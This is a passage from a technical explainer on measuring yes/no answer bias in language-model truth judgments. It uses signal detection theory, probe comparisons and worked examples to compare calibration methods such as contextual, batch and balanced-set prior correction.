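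Luna's verdict pull of +0.42 fits with its word term of −0.03 only if a pull of about 0.45 toward the word "no" offsets the verdict pull. The results for other labels show no such pull toward "no". Luna's pull was +0.02 toward the Chinese word for "yes", and +0.29 toward "I do" when the labels were "I do" and "I do not". English "no" might be different, but it seems more likely that Luna's preference for affirming arises mainly when it has to translate a yes or no into some other label.

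The wording of the reversed question also matters. In a further experiment, the paired questions were about two complementary actions instead of "approve" and "oppose", which is closer to the method of Cheung, Maier and Lieder. Luna's verdict pull fell from +0.42 to +0.13 with letters, from +0.39 to +0.13 with signs, and from +0.38 to +0.07 with digits. All three new intervals included zero. Its word term went from −0.03 to −0.29.

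One possible reason is that "approve" and "oppose" are imperfect opposites in a hard dilemma, since one can endorse an aim and object to the means. A model without a clear lean either way could then affirm both without any general preference for affirming. "True" and "false" are closer to exact opposites, so the +0.42 is a poor guide to how strongly Luna would affirm a factual statement. Sonnet 4.5's pull toward "no" is more consistent, and its word term strengthened from −0.70 to −0.85 with the new questions.

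Models are also often nearly certain about factual statements, more so than about moral dilemmas, and a pull of a given size changes a probability less when it is already near 0 or 1. A pull of 0.59 nats gives b = 0.29 if the model is undecided, but only 0.02 if its evidence term is 4. A factual version of the crossed design should therefore report log-odds and include statements about which the model is unsure.

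### Does the pull stay constant?

Huang's study fits a model that separates the pull from this effect of certainty:

p± = σ((θ ± m) / s), where σ turns log-odds into a probability.

Here θ is the stance from the acceptability ratings, m is the pull in the same units, and s measures how gradually the answer changes with the stance. In log-odds, the equation becomes θ/s ± m/s, an evidence term plus or minus a constant pull, as in the letter example.

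A model's certainty can hide a substantial pull toward a word. Gemini 3 Flash had a fitted pull toward "no" of 1.2 nats, but its word term was only −0.06 because it was undecided about just three of the dilemmas. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning had a word term of about zero even though 17 of the 18 dilemmas were close calls for it. That is better evidence of a weak pull, but the interval still includes a moderate one.

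*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* also tested the fit on ten new dilemmas, using the values of m and s for Haiku 4.5 to predict the model's average pulls before anyone decoded the yes/no answers. The predicted word term was −0.44 and the actual one was −0.49. The predicted position term was −0.37 and the actual one was −0.32, but reusing the old average would have been more accurate. Predictions for individual dilemmas correlated weakly with the results, at 0.20 for word and 0.39 for position. A constant pull therefore described the average lean fairly well, but it would be a rough correction for any single answer.

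Reasoning reduced some pulls more than others. Thinking removed most of Sonnet 4.5's pull toward "no". In Sonnet 4.6, maximum thinking reduced the position pull from −0.13 to −0.02 but left the word pull at about −0.15. As Luna's reasoning effort rose from none to high, its verdict pull fell from +0.42 to +0.22. Its apparent bias on the simple yes/no test stayed between −0.07 and −0.09, so that test alone would not have shown the improvement.

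The pulls can also change while the model's name stays the same. Between June and August 2026, Sonnet 4.6's measured position effect shrank from −0.176 to −0.091, but its yes/no contrast stayed at −0.273. An evaluator who corrects for a pull should measure it again when collecting new answers from a hosted model.

### When a model ignores the new mapping

This arithmetic assumes that the model uses the labels as the prompt defines them. Models seem to mostly do so when the labels are digits. When the prompt switched the labels so that 0 meant support, measured support among the models answering the survey fell from 65.7% to 58.7%. If they had ignored the switch, it would have fallen to 34.3%.

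Labels that already have a meaning are riskier. In some versions of the crossed design, "I do" means no and "I do not" means yes. One can work out a model's apparent stance under each mapping from the published averages. Negative values favour the moral rule and positive values favour harm for the greater good.

| Configuration | Labels | Stance, first label means yes | Stance, first label means no |
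|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking off | A / B | −0.35 | −0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking off | I do / I do not | −0.42 | +0.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | A / B | −0.25 | −0.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | Chinese yes / no | −0.27 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low reasoning | Chinese yes / no | −0.14 | −0.11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning | I do / I do not | +0.71 | +0.68 |

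When the answers were letters, reversing which one meant yes hardly affected the stance. When they were "I do" and "I do not", Haiku's stance appeared to reverse, apparently because it used "I do not" in its ordinary sense whatever the prompt said. Asked whether it approved, it wrote "I do not" in about 81% of replies when the phrase meant no and 94% when it meant yes. Luna's apparent stance also reversed with the Chinese words when it did not reason, but not when it reasoned a little. Gemini 3 Flash, which reasoned at length, followed the mapping even when it contradicted the words' ordinary meanings.

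For judgments of correctness, the closest evidence comes from Jang, Lee and colleagues, who found that AUROC dropped when "False" stood for "correct". Confusion about what the words stood for could have caused the drop, but a constant pull toward one word could not.

The swap formula is badly misleading when a model ignores the reversed mapping. Suppose a model is confident that a statement is true, with log-odds of 4 under the ordinary mapping of "Yes" and "No". If it keeps writing "Yes" after the prompt has reversed the two words, its log-odds for "true" become −4. The formula then gives J = 0 and w = 4, as if the model had no view of the statement and a very strong pull toward "Yes", when it actually has a confident view and little or no pull toward the word.

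Statements with obvious answers reveal this error. If a model calls "Paris is in France" true under one mapping and false under the other, the evaluator should either choose labels that have no meaning of their own or discard the reversed prompt. Even letters need balancing. Opus 5 without thinking had a pull of 0.32 toward B over A but almost none between 1 and 2, so a label pair that looks neutral may still bias a given model.

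## Does the bias move the threshold or spoil the ranking of statements?

If a bias toward "No" lowers the log-odds of every statement by the same amount, true statements still tend to score above false ones, and a scorer only has to move the threshold between "Yes" and "No". If the strength of the bias varies from statement to statement, it can also place false statements above true ones, which moving the threshold doesn't correct.

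Accuracy alone can't distinguish a shifted threshold from a spoiled ranking. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two models on When2Call, a test of whether a model knows when to use a tool. Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. But Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have. The models were about equally good at separating cases that needed the tool from cases that didn't, but they needed opposite corrections.

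### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people make uncertain perceptual decisions, measures the two kinds of error separately. For truth judgments, the hit rate H is the share of true statements that the model affirms, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of false statements that it affirms. The function z, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, converts each rate into a number of standard deviations, so that z(0.50) = 0, z(0.84) = 1 and z(0.16) = −1. Then

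d' = z(H) − z(FA) and c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2.

Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the mean log-odds of true statements and that of false statements, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those means. A positive c indicates a bias toward No, and a negative c a bias toward Yes. Both measures assume that the log-odds of true and false statements are normally distributed with the same spread.

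The area under the ROC curve, which plots H against FA for every threshold, doesn't depend on that assumption. This area, called AUROC in earlier sections and AUC here, is the chance that a true statement scores higher than a false one. If the assumption holds, AUC = Φ(d' / √2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

The formulas for d' and c fail when a model gives the same answer to every true statement or every false statement, because z(0) and z(1) are infinite. A common remedy is the log-linear correction, which *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies to refusals. The correction adds 0.5 to the number of "Yes" answers and 1 to the number of statements. A model that answers "Yes" to none of 748 statements then gets a rate of 0.5 / 749 and a z of −3.2. This keeps d' and c finite, but it makes the largest possible c depend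 on the size of the test set.

### What a constant label prior does

Suppose half the statements in a test set are true, and the log-odds have a mean of +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, with a standard deviation of 1. A label prior of −1.5 nats then shifts every statement's log-odds towards "No".

| | No label prior | Label prior of −1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-odds, true statements | +1.0 | −0.5 |
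| Mean log-odds, false statements | −1.0 | −2.5 |
| Hit rate | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.16 | 0.006 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 65% |
| d' | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| c | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The model now rejects 69% of the true statements, but the ranking of statements hasn't changed, so d' and AUC stay the same. Moving the threshold from 0 to −1.5 would recover the full 84%. The prior would not affect someone who only uses the scores to pick the most doubtful statements for checking.

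Anyone who reads the scores as probabilities would notice the bias. The average renormalized probability falls from 0.50 to about 0.25, although half of the statements are true. The two normal curves imply that a statement with observed log-odds L has correct log-odds of 2L + 3, so a statement that the model scores at 0.50 is true with a probability of 0.95. The 3 comes from the label prior. Without the prior, the correct log-odds would be 2L, so the scores were already too close to 0.50. The factor of 2 is an error of scale that a temperature adjustment can correct.

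How much a label prior lowers accuracy depends on how widely the evidence varies. If the means were +3 and −3 and the standard deviation were 3, d' would still be 2, but the same −1.5 nats would lower accuracy only from 84% to 81%. Readers can therefore tell little about a prior's effect from its size in nats unless the evaluator also reports the spread of the log-odds.

### A model that always says "Yes"

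The small model Qwen3-0.6B comes close to the textbook case. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave it lists of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed, "YES or NO". Half of the 1,200 conclusions followed, and the other half contained one change in meaning that made them invalid. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

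The model's log-odds nevertheless ranked the conclusions well, with an AUC of 0.887. All the log-odds were positive, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single new threshold on 29 of the set's 30 logical structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. Accuracy rose to 81.0%. With normal distributions of equal spread, an AUC of 0.887 corresponds to a d' of 1.71 and allows an accuracy of about 80%, so the new threshold achieved practically all the accuracy that the ranking allowed.

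The best threshold was about 2.93 nats. A prior of that size multiplies the odds of "YES" by 19, but it could hide the evidence completely only because the log-odds had a standard deviation of only about 0.6 nats.

Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect as the new threshold. They moved the average log-odds from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01 and raised accuracy to 81.9%, while AUC hardly changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. Kadavath and colleagues similarly observed in 2022 that examples improved calibration much more than the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. However, the examples did more than add a constant to the log-odds. Many conclusions changed rank (the rank correlation between the log-odds with and without examples was 0.79), even though the ranking as a whole was no worse.

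Villuri and colleagues then varied the wording, the labels and the order of the options for five models. In the 90 combinations with meaningful labels, accuracy fell as the average log-odds moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93), and it was at chance once the average was more than about two standard deviations from zero. The ranking varied much less. For Phi-3.5-mini, for example, AUC stayed between 0.954 and 0.968. In these cases, most of the sensitivity to the prompt came from where the threshold lay.

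The other 30 combinations used arbitrary symbols, such as B for a conclusion that followed and A for one that didn't. With one order of the options, Qwen3-4B had an AUC of 0.03, so it ranked nearly every invalid conclusion above every valid one. Moving the threshold left accuracy at about 50%. The model evidently attached its verdicts to the wrong symbols, much as Claude Haiku 4.5 did when "I do not" stood for yes.

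The extreme offset also seems to be a weakness of very small models. With the ordinary labels, the log-odds were positive 46.5% of the time for the 4-billion-parameter model and 53.1% of the time for the 8-billion-parameter model, close to an even split. All of these tests used synthetic logic problems in English, so they show that a label prior can behave like a constant, but not how often it does so on ordinary factual statements.

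### When the ranking itself is wrong

Factual statements are a harder case for the constant-prior account. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested six open-weight base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, along with their post-trained versions. The prompt asked whether a statement was true or false, and the model answered "True" or "False".

The main test used two public sets of 748 matched pairs, each with one true statement and one false one. One set covered diverse facts. The other contained negated statements about geography, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", which is true because Bokaro is in India. A third set had the same geographic statements without the negation. Laubrock tested only OLMo 2 and Apertus on this third set, and all their checkpoints ranked its statements almost perfectly.

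Laubrock's scoring removed several of the problems described in earlier sections. Laubrock added up the probabilities of each label's spellings with and without a leading space, included the probability that the word ended there, and averaged the log-odds over both orders of the answer options. The d' values don't depend on the threshold because they are calculated from the AUC, as d' = √2 × z(AUC). With 748 pairs, the highest possible d' is 4.54.

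For comparison, Laubrock trained a linear probe on each model. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether a statement is true. It measures how much information about the truth a researcher can extract at a given point in the model, but not whether the model uses that information to answer.

For negated statements, the probes reached an AUC of 1 on every base model. The models' answers were often much worse, as these d' values show.

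| Model | Negated, base answers | Negated, final answers | Diverse facts, base probe | Diverse facts, base answers | Diverse facts, final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 | 2.15 | 1.79 | 1.84 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 1.95 | 1.41 | 1.68 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 | 1.89 | 1.61 | 1.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 2.28 | 1.94 | 1.77 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 | 1.82 | 0.81 | 1.46 |
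| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 | 2.24 | 1.64 | 1.97 |

The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" to almost every negated statement, with criteria of 2.6 and 3.0 respectively. A criterion of 2.6 corresponds to about one "True" in 200 answers, and 3.0 is close to the maximum of 3.2 for a set of this size. From the answers alone, both models appear to have a very strong label prior and no other problem.

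A label prior can't explain the ranking, because it adds the same constant to every statement's log-odds. OLMo 2's d' of 0.80 corresponds to an AUC of 0.71. With normal distributions of equal spread, even the best threshold would give it an accuracy of only 66%. For Apertus, the AUC is 0.27, so in about three out of four comparisons between a true and a false statement, the false one got the higher log-odds for "True". A negative d' therefore requires an evidence term that is higher on average for false statements.

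Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, raised d' to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and 4.54 for Apertus. With a well-placed threshold, a d' of 3.36 allows an accuracy of about 95%, up from 66% for OLMo 2 before fine-tuning. Correcting the label prior could not have produced this gain.

#### Why were the statements in the wrong order?

Laubrock's results suggest that the base models did not account for the word "not". A probe trained to separate true from false simple statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", tended to score false negated statements above true ones, with a d' of −1.28 for OLMo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus. The probe apparently detected whether the city and the country belonged together, so it would score "Bokaro is not in India" as true and "Bokaro is not in China" as false. After supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of probe tended to score true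 negated statements higher, with a d' of +0.69 for OLMo 2 and +3.05 for Apertus. Laubrock didn't test whether the models' answers followed this signal statement by statement, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

Another experiment also suggests that the label words did not cause the poor ranking, at least for OLMo 2. Laubrock copied the internal states at the statement's tokens from the fine-tuned model into the base model at layer 12 of 32. The base model's upper layers then produced answers with a d' of 2.59, compared with 0.34 for the base model without the copied states and 3.09 for the fine-tuned model on the same 100 pairs. The base model could thus rank the statements well once it received a better representation of them. In Apertus, copying the statement's states transferred at most 23% of the improvement. Most of the improvement came from the positions after the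 statement, where the prompt asks for a one-word answer.

Putting the statement before the question lowered d' further in the base models, to −0.14 for OLMo 2 and −2.13 for Apertus, while the fine-tuned versions reached 3.42 and 4.54. An evaluator who tested only the base models might have blamed the prompt order, but the fine-tuned models performed well with either order.

Post-training doesn't always improve the ranking. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already ranked the negated statements perfectly, and post-training made OLMo 3 slightly worse. When Laubrock asked the models whether a person or an AI had written German texts, post-training lowered d' by an average of 0.34 across the six model families. This may be because the fine-tuning data for OLMo 2 and Apertus contained thousands of true-or-false tasks, while a keyword search found no requests to judge authorship.

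#### Diverse facts

On diverse facts, the answers came much closer to the probes. The base version of OLMo 2 had a d' of 1.79 against 2.15 for its probe, or an AUC of 0.90 against 0.94. These statements contain no negation for a model to miss, so the main limit was probably how many of the facts the models knew. Adding the same constant to every score leaves d' unchanged, so a high d' doesn't mean that the label prior was small.

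The Gemma 3 base models need separate treatment because they put only 18% to 32% of their probability on the two labels. Gemma 3 4B had the largest gap between answers and probe on diverse facts, with scores of 0.81 and 1.82, and post-training raised the score for its answers to 1.46. The base model may have failed to use what it had represented, or it may merely not have been answering in the requested format. Laubrock advises caution with these values and, in the authorship experiment, excluded conditions with less than 30% of the probability on the two labels from the statistical comparisons.

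### A mixture of threshold and ranking effects

In the authorship experiment, Laubrock also compared the two orders of the answer options without averaging them. Changing the order moved c by 0.78 on average and d' by 0.16, in no consistent direction. Many of the individual changes in d' were too small to distinguish from chance, so its average partly reflects sampling error. Position pull thus mostly shifted the threshold, though not by a perfectly constant amount. The shift could be very large in base models. OLMo 2 called 89% of a set of short chat messages AI-written with one order and 0% with the other.

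A high c can come from any of the pulls separated in the previous section, or from a requirement for strong evidence before answering "Yes". Dong and colleagues tried to isolate that requirement. Their questions describe a situation and a tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and ask whether using the tool is a wise choice. A rule scores how much the tool would help from −3 to +3, and "Yes" is correct when the score is positive. They fitted a curve to each model's share of "Yes" answers as a function of the score, and took the score where the curve crossed one half as the criterion.

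The criterion was positive for 18 of 21 models, so they said "Yes" less often than the rule warranted. Dong and colleagues then asked reversed questions, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where a model endorses the tool by answering "No". As with swapped letters, the mean of the criteria from the two wordings estimates the threshold on the evidence, and half their difference estimates the preference for "No".

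In four of the 16 models tested this way (three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B), the preference for "No" explained most of the threshold. The preference was worth 3 to 4 points on the evidence scale, and the threshold that remained was within one point of zero. The other twelve models' thresholds were still too high after the correction. Because "No" rejects the question's claim in both wordings, this preference combines a pull toward the word "No" with a pull toward rejecting the claim.

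The criterion's size is less reliable than its sign, because in nine of the 21 models the share of "Yes" answers never reached one half at any score, so the criterion depends on extending the fitted curve. The models' answers also depended on whether a tool helped but hardly on how much, and no model answered "Yes" reliably more often at +3 than at +1. These questions are about actions, so there may be practical reasons for caution that don't apply to questions about plain facts.

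### Does temperature change the ranking?

In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether changing the temperature moves a model's threshold without affecting its sensitivity. The test used two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and the Llama base model. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, for a total of 168,000 trials. The evidence was the average log-probability per token of the model's answer, and the AUC measured how well this evidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones.

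From the lowest to the highest temperature setting, AUC rose by 0.071 to 0.146, depending on the model and question set. For the Llama base model on trivia questions, AUC rose from 0.751 to 0.857 and the criterion moved from −2.51 to −1.43, while the share of questions answered correctly fell from 59.2% to 33.6%. At a high temperature, the model wrote different answers, and the log-probabilities of the right and wrong ones were further apart. Since it also answered fewer questions correctly, the higher AUC doesn't mean that it knew more.

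That result doesn't apply to truth judgments read from the label probabilities. The statement is fixed, the model generates no text, and temperature only rescales the log-odds. Rescaling changes neither AUC nor the criterion at a 50/50 cutoff.

Temperature matters if the evaluator samples one answer per statement. Drawing "Yes" with a probability of 0.69 is like adding random noise to the log-odds and then checking whether the sum is positive. In the worked example with the label prior, answers sampled at temperature 1 would give a d' of about 1.0 and a c of about 0.75, half the values computed from the log-odds. At temperature 2, they would fall to about 0.6 and 0.4. The model would look less sensitive and less biased, although its log-odds at temperature 1 hadn't changed.

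### When the spreads differ

Cacioli also tested the assumption that the evidence varies equally for correct and incorrect answers. If it does, a plot of z(H) against z(FA) for many thresholds is a straight line with a slope of 1. The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature, typically between 0.52 and 0.84. This means that the evidence varied more for correct answers, perhaps because a model gets some answers right with high confidence and others with little.

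When the log-odds of true and false statements have unequal spreads, a constant label prior can look like a change in sensitivity. Suppose the log-odds of true statements have a mean of +1 and a standard deviation of 2, and those of false statements have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. At a threshold of zero, z(H) is 0.5 and z(FA) is −1, so d' is 1.5. A label prior of −1.5 lowers z(H) to −0.25 and z(FA) to −2.5, which raises d' to 2.25. The model seems to have become better at telling true from false, but the order of the statements is the same and the AUC is still 0.81.

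Cacioli's evidence for unequal spreads is weaker than the 42 slopes suggest. Each slope estimates a ratio of spreads, and a separately fitted statistical model should give the same ratio. For the Llama base model on trivia questions, however, the slope was 0.78 but the fitted ratio was 1.17, which implies that the incorrect answers varied more. A human check of 1,200 judgments also found a missed-match rate of 30.1%, where a missed match is a correct answer that the automatic scoring marked as wrong. These errors put correct answers in the incorrect group, which can distort the spreads of both groups.

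The study also concerned the probability of whole answers, so its slopes can't be used for "Yes" and "No". An evaluator who has truth-judgment log-odds can compare their spread for true and false statements. If the spreads differ noticeably, AUC is a safer measure of ranking than a d' calculated from a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates.

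## How can the label prior be estimated and subtracted?

If a label prior adds the same amount to every statement's log-odds, a scorer can remove it by subtracting that amount:

corrected L(s) = L(s) − b̂,

where b̂ is an estimate of the label prior b. This is prior correction, which several papers call "calibration". It has the same effect on the verdicts as moving the threshold from 0 to b̂. The subtraction is easy, but b̂ is hard to find because a model's log-odds for a real statement contain both the prior and the evidence. Each of the following methods needs a different assumption to separate them.

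| Method | Estimate of the prior | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Empty input | Log-odds with no prompt at all | The preference for a word doesn't depend on the prompt |
| Contextual calibration | Log-odds when "N/A" or something similar replaces the statement | The replacement favours neither answer |
| Domain-context calibration | Log-odds for random words from the test texts | Random words contain no evidence |
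| Batch calibration | Mean log-odds over unlabeled statements | The evidence in the batch averages zero |
| RBCorr | Mean log-odds over equal numbers of true and false statements | Evidence is equally strong for both kinds |

### Inputs without a statement

The empty-input correction, which Bhatt and Ivanova call Generic, uses the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" right after the start-of-text token. These probabilities reflect how likely the model is to begin a text with either word, which may have little to do with its bias toward either word after a question.

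In tests on 16 models, the correction was unreliable. On questions with a short context and two worked examples in the prompt, it reversed the average bias and made it slightly larger. On general-knowledge questions without examples, it reversed the bias and halved its size, but average accuracy fell by 13% of its original value. When the general-knowledge prompt contained examples, 44% of the bias remained.

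Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, kept the prompt and replaced only the item to be judged with a content-free input. In one of their prompts, two film reviews labelled "Negative" and "Positive" came before the input "N/A". GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, so b̂ = ln(0.618 / 0.382) = 0.48 nats. Contextual calibration divides each label's probability by its probability after the content-free input, which for two labels is equivalent to subtracting b̂ from the log-odds. The domain-conditional PMI score does the same with a different neutral prompt.

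Because the prompt stays in place, the estimate includes the influence of the worked examples, which can be large. When Zhao and colleagues reversed the order of two examples, the accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 fell from 88.5% to 51.3%. With eight examples, contextual calibration raised that model's average accuracy on film reviews from 54.0% to 82.0%. It helped much less on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, changing the largest GPT-3's accuracy by −0.7 to +1.7 points, depending on the number of examples.

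#### "N/A" may have an answer

Contextual calibration relies on its replacement text being neutral, but even content-free text can favour a label. Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy on film reviews rose from 66.5% without correction to 69.1% when the replacement was "the" and to 79.4% when it was "the man". They therefore averaged the probabilities from three replacements: "N/A", a placeholder for a masked word, and an empty string.

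*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) found that using "N/A" to estimate and subtract GPT-J's label prior pushed the model's sentiment judgments toward "positive". GPT-J apparently treated "N/A" as somewhat negative, so the correction subtracted too much from the "negative" label.

The problem can be worse when the prompt compares two texts. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Batch Calibration* that a model may judge "N/A" to follow from "N/A" because the two strings are identical. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S from 81.2% to 56.9%.

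A truth-judgment prompt may have a similar problem. "Statement: N/A. Is this statement true?" has a sensible answer, "No", because the prompt contains no true statement. If a model answered "No" for this reason, b̂ would be negative even if the model had no preference for the word, and the correction would push every real statement toward "Yes".

#### Random words from the same subject

Fei and colleagues replaced "N/A" with random words from the texts the model was about to classify. They drew as many words as an average text contains, averaged the label probabilities over 20 such draws, and divided the model's label probabilities for each real text by that average. They called this domain-context calibration.

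When GPT-J classified tweets as "hate" or "neutral", its estimated label prior depended heavily on the words used as input. The model had no preference when given random English words, but it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 when given random words from the tweets, a shift of 2.9 nats in log-odds. On three sets of tweets with eight examples in the prompt, contextual calibration lowered the average F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) from 50.8 to 48.4, while domain-context calibration raised it to 64.2.

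But the correction counts the whole shift caused by a set's vocabulary as bias, even though many slurs in a set of tweets are some reason to expect hateful ones. It worked well on a test set with nearly equal numbers of hateful and neutral tweets, but it could make the predictions worse on a set where most tweets are hateful.

Replacing the statement with random words has the same problem as replacing it with "N/A", because a model asked whether "river the into Black eleven" is true has good reason to answer "No". Domain-context calibration also lowered PaLM 2-S's accuracy on QNLI, to 65.6%.

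### Averages over real statements

Batch calibration, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, avoids artificial inputs. It averages the model's outputs over the unlabeled test items themselves. In log-odds, for n statements,

b̂ = (1/n) Σ L(sᵢ) = b + mean evidence.

The estimate equals the label prior only if the evidence averages to zero. On 13 classification tasks with one example per class in the prompt, the correction raised the average accuracy of PaLM 2-S from 66.2% to 74.4% and that of the larger PaLM 2-L from 75.2% to 81.1%. Contextual calibration lowered the smaller model's accuracy to 62.4% and raised the larger model's to 77.8%.

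Batch calibration made some results worse. PaLM 2-L fell from 82.6% to 79.6% on QQP, which asks whether two questions are duplicates. With no examples in the prompt, PaLM 2-S fell from 85.7% to 67.9% on CB, an entailment set with only 56 test items. Zhou and colleagues do not analyse these losses, but unbalanced labels in the test sets are one possible cause.

Subtracting the mean log-odds of an imbalanced batch can reduce accuracy. Suppose a model has no label prior, and its log-odds have a mean of +2 for true statements and −2 for false ones, with a standard deviation of 1. If 90% of the batch is true, the mean log-odds are 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6. Subtracting 1.6 makes the model reject about a third of the true statements, and accuracy falls from 98% to 69%. Such an imbalance could easily occur with P(True), because most of a good model's own answers are correct.

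#### Two corrections of the same log-odds

In this invented example, a batch contains four true statements and two false ones, and the log-odds for "N/A" are −1.0. The six statements' log-odds average −0.4.

| Statement | Original log-odds | Contextual, b̂ = −1.0 | Batch, b̂ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | +1.8 | +2.8 | +2.2 |
| True | +1.2 | +2.2 | +1.6 |
| True | −0.1 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| True | −0.6 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
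| False | −1.9 | −0.9 | −1.5 |
| False | −2.8 | −1.8 | −2.4 |

Without calibration, the model rejects two true statements. Contextual calibration corrects both verdicts, but batch calibration corrects only one. The fourth statement gets a probability of 0.60 with contextual calibration and 0.45 with batch calibration.

The batch estimate is too close to zero because the batch has twice as many true statements as false ones, and the positive evidence from the extra true statements offsets part of the lean toward "No". If we average the true and false statements separately and take the midpoint of the two means, b̂ is −0.89 and all six verdicts are correct, but this requires knowing which statements are true.

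Contextual calibration works here only because "N/A" happened to give a suitable value. If the log-odds for "N/A" had been lower, at −2.2, subtracting them would have raised the first false statement from −1.9 to +0.3 and changed the model's answer to "Yes".

The estimate also depends on the kind of average. Dividing by the mean probability usually gives a different result from subtracting the mean log-probability, although Zhou and colleagues describe the two as equivalent. In this example, the mean probability of "Yes" is 0.44, which gives a b̂ of −0.24 instead of −0.40.

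#### A balanced set of labeled statements

An evaluator can avoid the imbalance by estimating b̂ from statements of which half are known to be true. For their Specific correction, Bhatt and Ivanova used data that were balanced overall. They estimated the bias on 80% of a question set, corrected the remaining 20%, and rotated the parts until they had corrected every question. Their correction term is half the mean log-odds because they apply it to both labels in opposite directions. They write that the term should be added to "Yes", which would double the bias, but the bias nearly vanished in their results, so the printed sign is probably a mistake. Average accuracy rose by between 1.4% and 7.2% of its original value.

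*RBCorr*, by the same researchers, needs fewer questions. It draws a small set with equal numbers of each correct answer, computes each label's mean log-probability, and subtracts these means from the labels' log-probabilities on the remaining questions. The researchers tried sets of 20 to 1,000 questions, drawing 100 sets of each size. Larger sets improved accuracy only slightly, and the researchers chose to use 100 questions.

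A sample of 100 balanced statements can be enough because its sampling error is small. If the log-odds of true and false statements each have a standard deviation of 1 nat, the standard error of b̂ is 0.1 nats. Batch calibration can work with about 10 unlabeled items, according to Zhou and colleagues, but its estimate also varies with how many of them are true. If the log-odds average +2 for true statements and −2 for false ones, its standard error with 10 items would be about 0.7 nats.

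Even a balanced set doesn't guarantee that b̂ is the label prior. Suppose a model has no bias toward either word, but its scores are further from zero for true statements than for false ones, with means of +3 and −1. Their midpoint is +1, so RBCorr would subtract 1 from every score. This gives the most accurate threshold if the two sets of scores have equal spread, but the +1 doesn't reflect a bias toward "Yes". Swapping the labels can isolate such a bias without assuming that the means of an unbiased model are symmetric around zero, if the model follows the new mapping.

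### Measuring bias separately from accuracy

Accuracy is a poor measure of how much bias a correction removed. It can rise while a strong lean remains, or stay the same when the lean disappears. *RBCorr* therefore also reports the total variation distance (TVD) between the correct labels and the model's answers:

TVD = ½ Σ |G(x) − M(x)|,

where G(x) is the share of questions whose correct label is x, M(x) is the share that the model answers with x, and the sum runs over the labels. On a balanced yes/no set, TVD is the distance of the "Yes" share from one half. A model that says "No" 70% of the time has a TVD of 0.20.

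A TVD of zero does not prove that a model judges statements well, since tossing a coin would also give a value near zero. It can also result from opposite biases on different kinds of statement cancelling out. Centring the log-odds on a balanced set will almost inevitably lower TVD on similar questions, so a drop is weak evidence that b̂ equals the label prior.

*Beyond Performance* (Reif and Schwartz, 2024) used two other measures on 279 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon models. One of them, the relative standard deviation (RSD), is the standard deviation of a model's accuracies on each correct label, divided by its overall accuracy. Suppose a model gets 90% of false statements and 30% of true ones right on a balanced set. The standard deviation of those two accuracies is 0.30 and the overall accuracy is 0.60, so the RSD is 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5.

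The BiasScore uses the model's label probabilities instead of its verdicts. It averages these probabilities over the items with each correct label, averages those results so that every label counts equally, and takes the TVD from an even split. A model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.55 and "No" 0.45 on every item would have a BiasScore of only 0.05, but its RSD would be 1 because it would always answer "Yes".

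Instruction tuning lowered RSD but often raised the BiasScore, which suggests that the tuned models spread their errors more evenly across labels but gave some labels more extreme probabilities. With two or fewer examples in the prompt, Llama 2 base models had an RSD of around 0.9. On a balanced two-label task, this would correspond to, for example, 95% accuracy on one label and 5% on the other. With eight examples, RSD was still about 0.4.

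Reif and Schwartz also found that contextual calibration gave little or no improvement and made instruction-tuned models more biased. Domain-context calibration helped when the prompt had few examples, but it mostly failed with instruction-tuned models and eight or more examples. Strings like "N/A" or random words are rare in these models' training data, which may be why the models' outputs on such strings are a poor guide to their bias on normal inputs.

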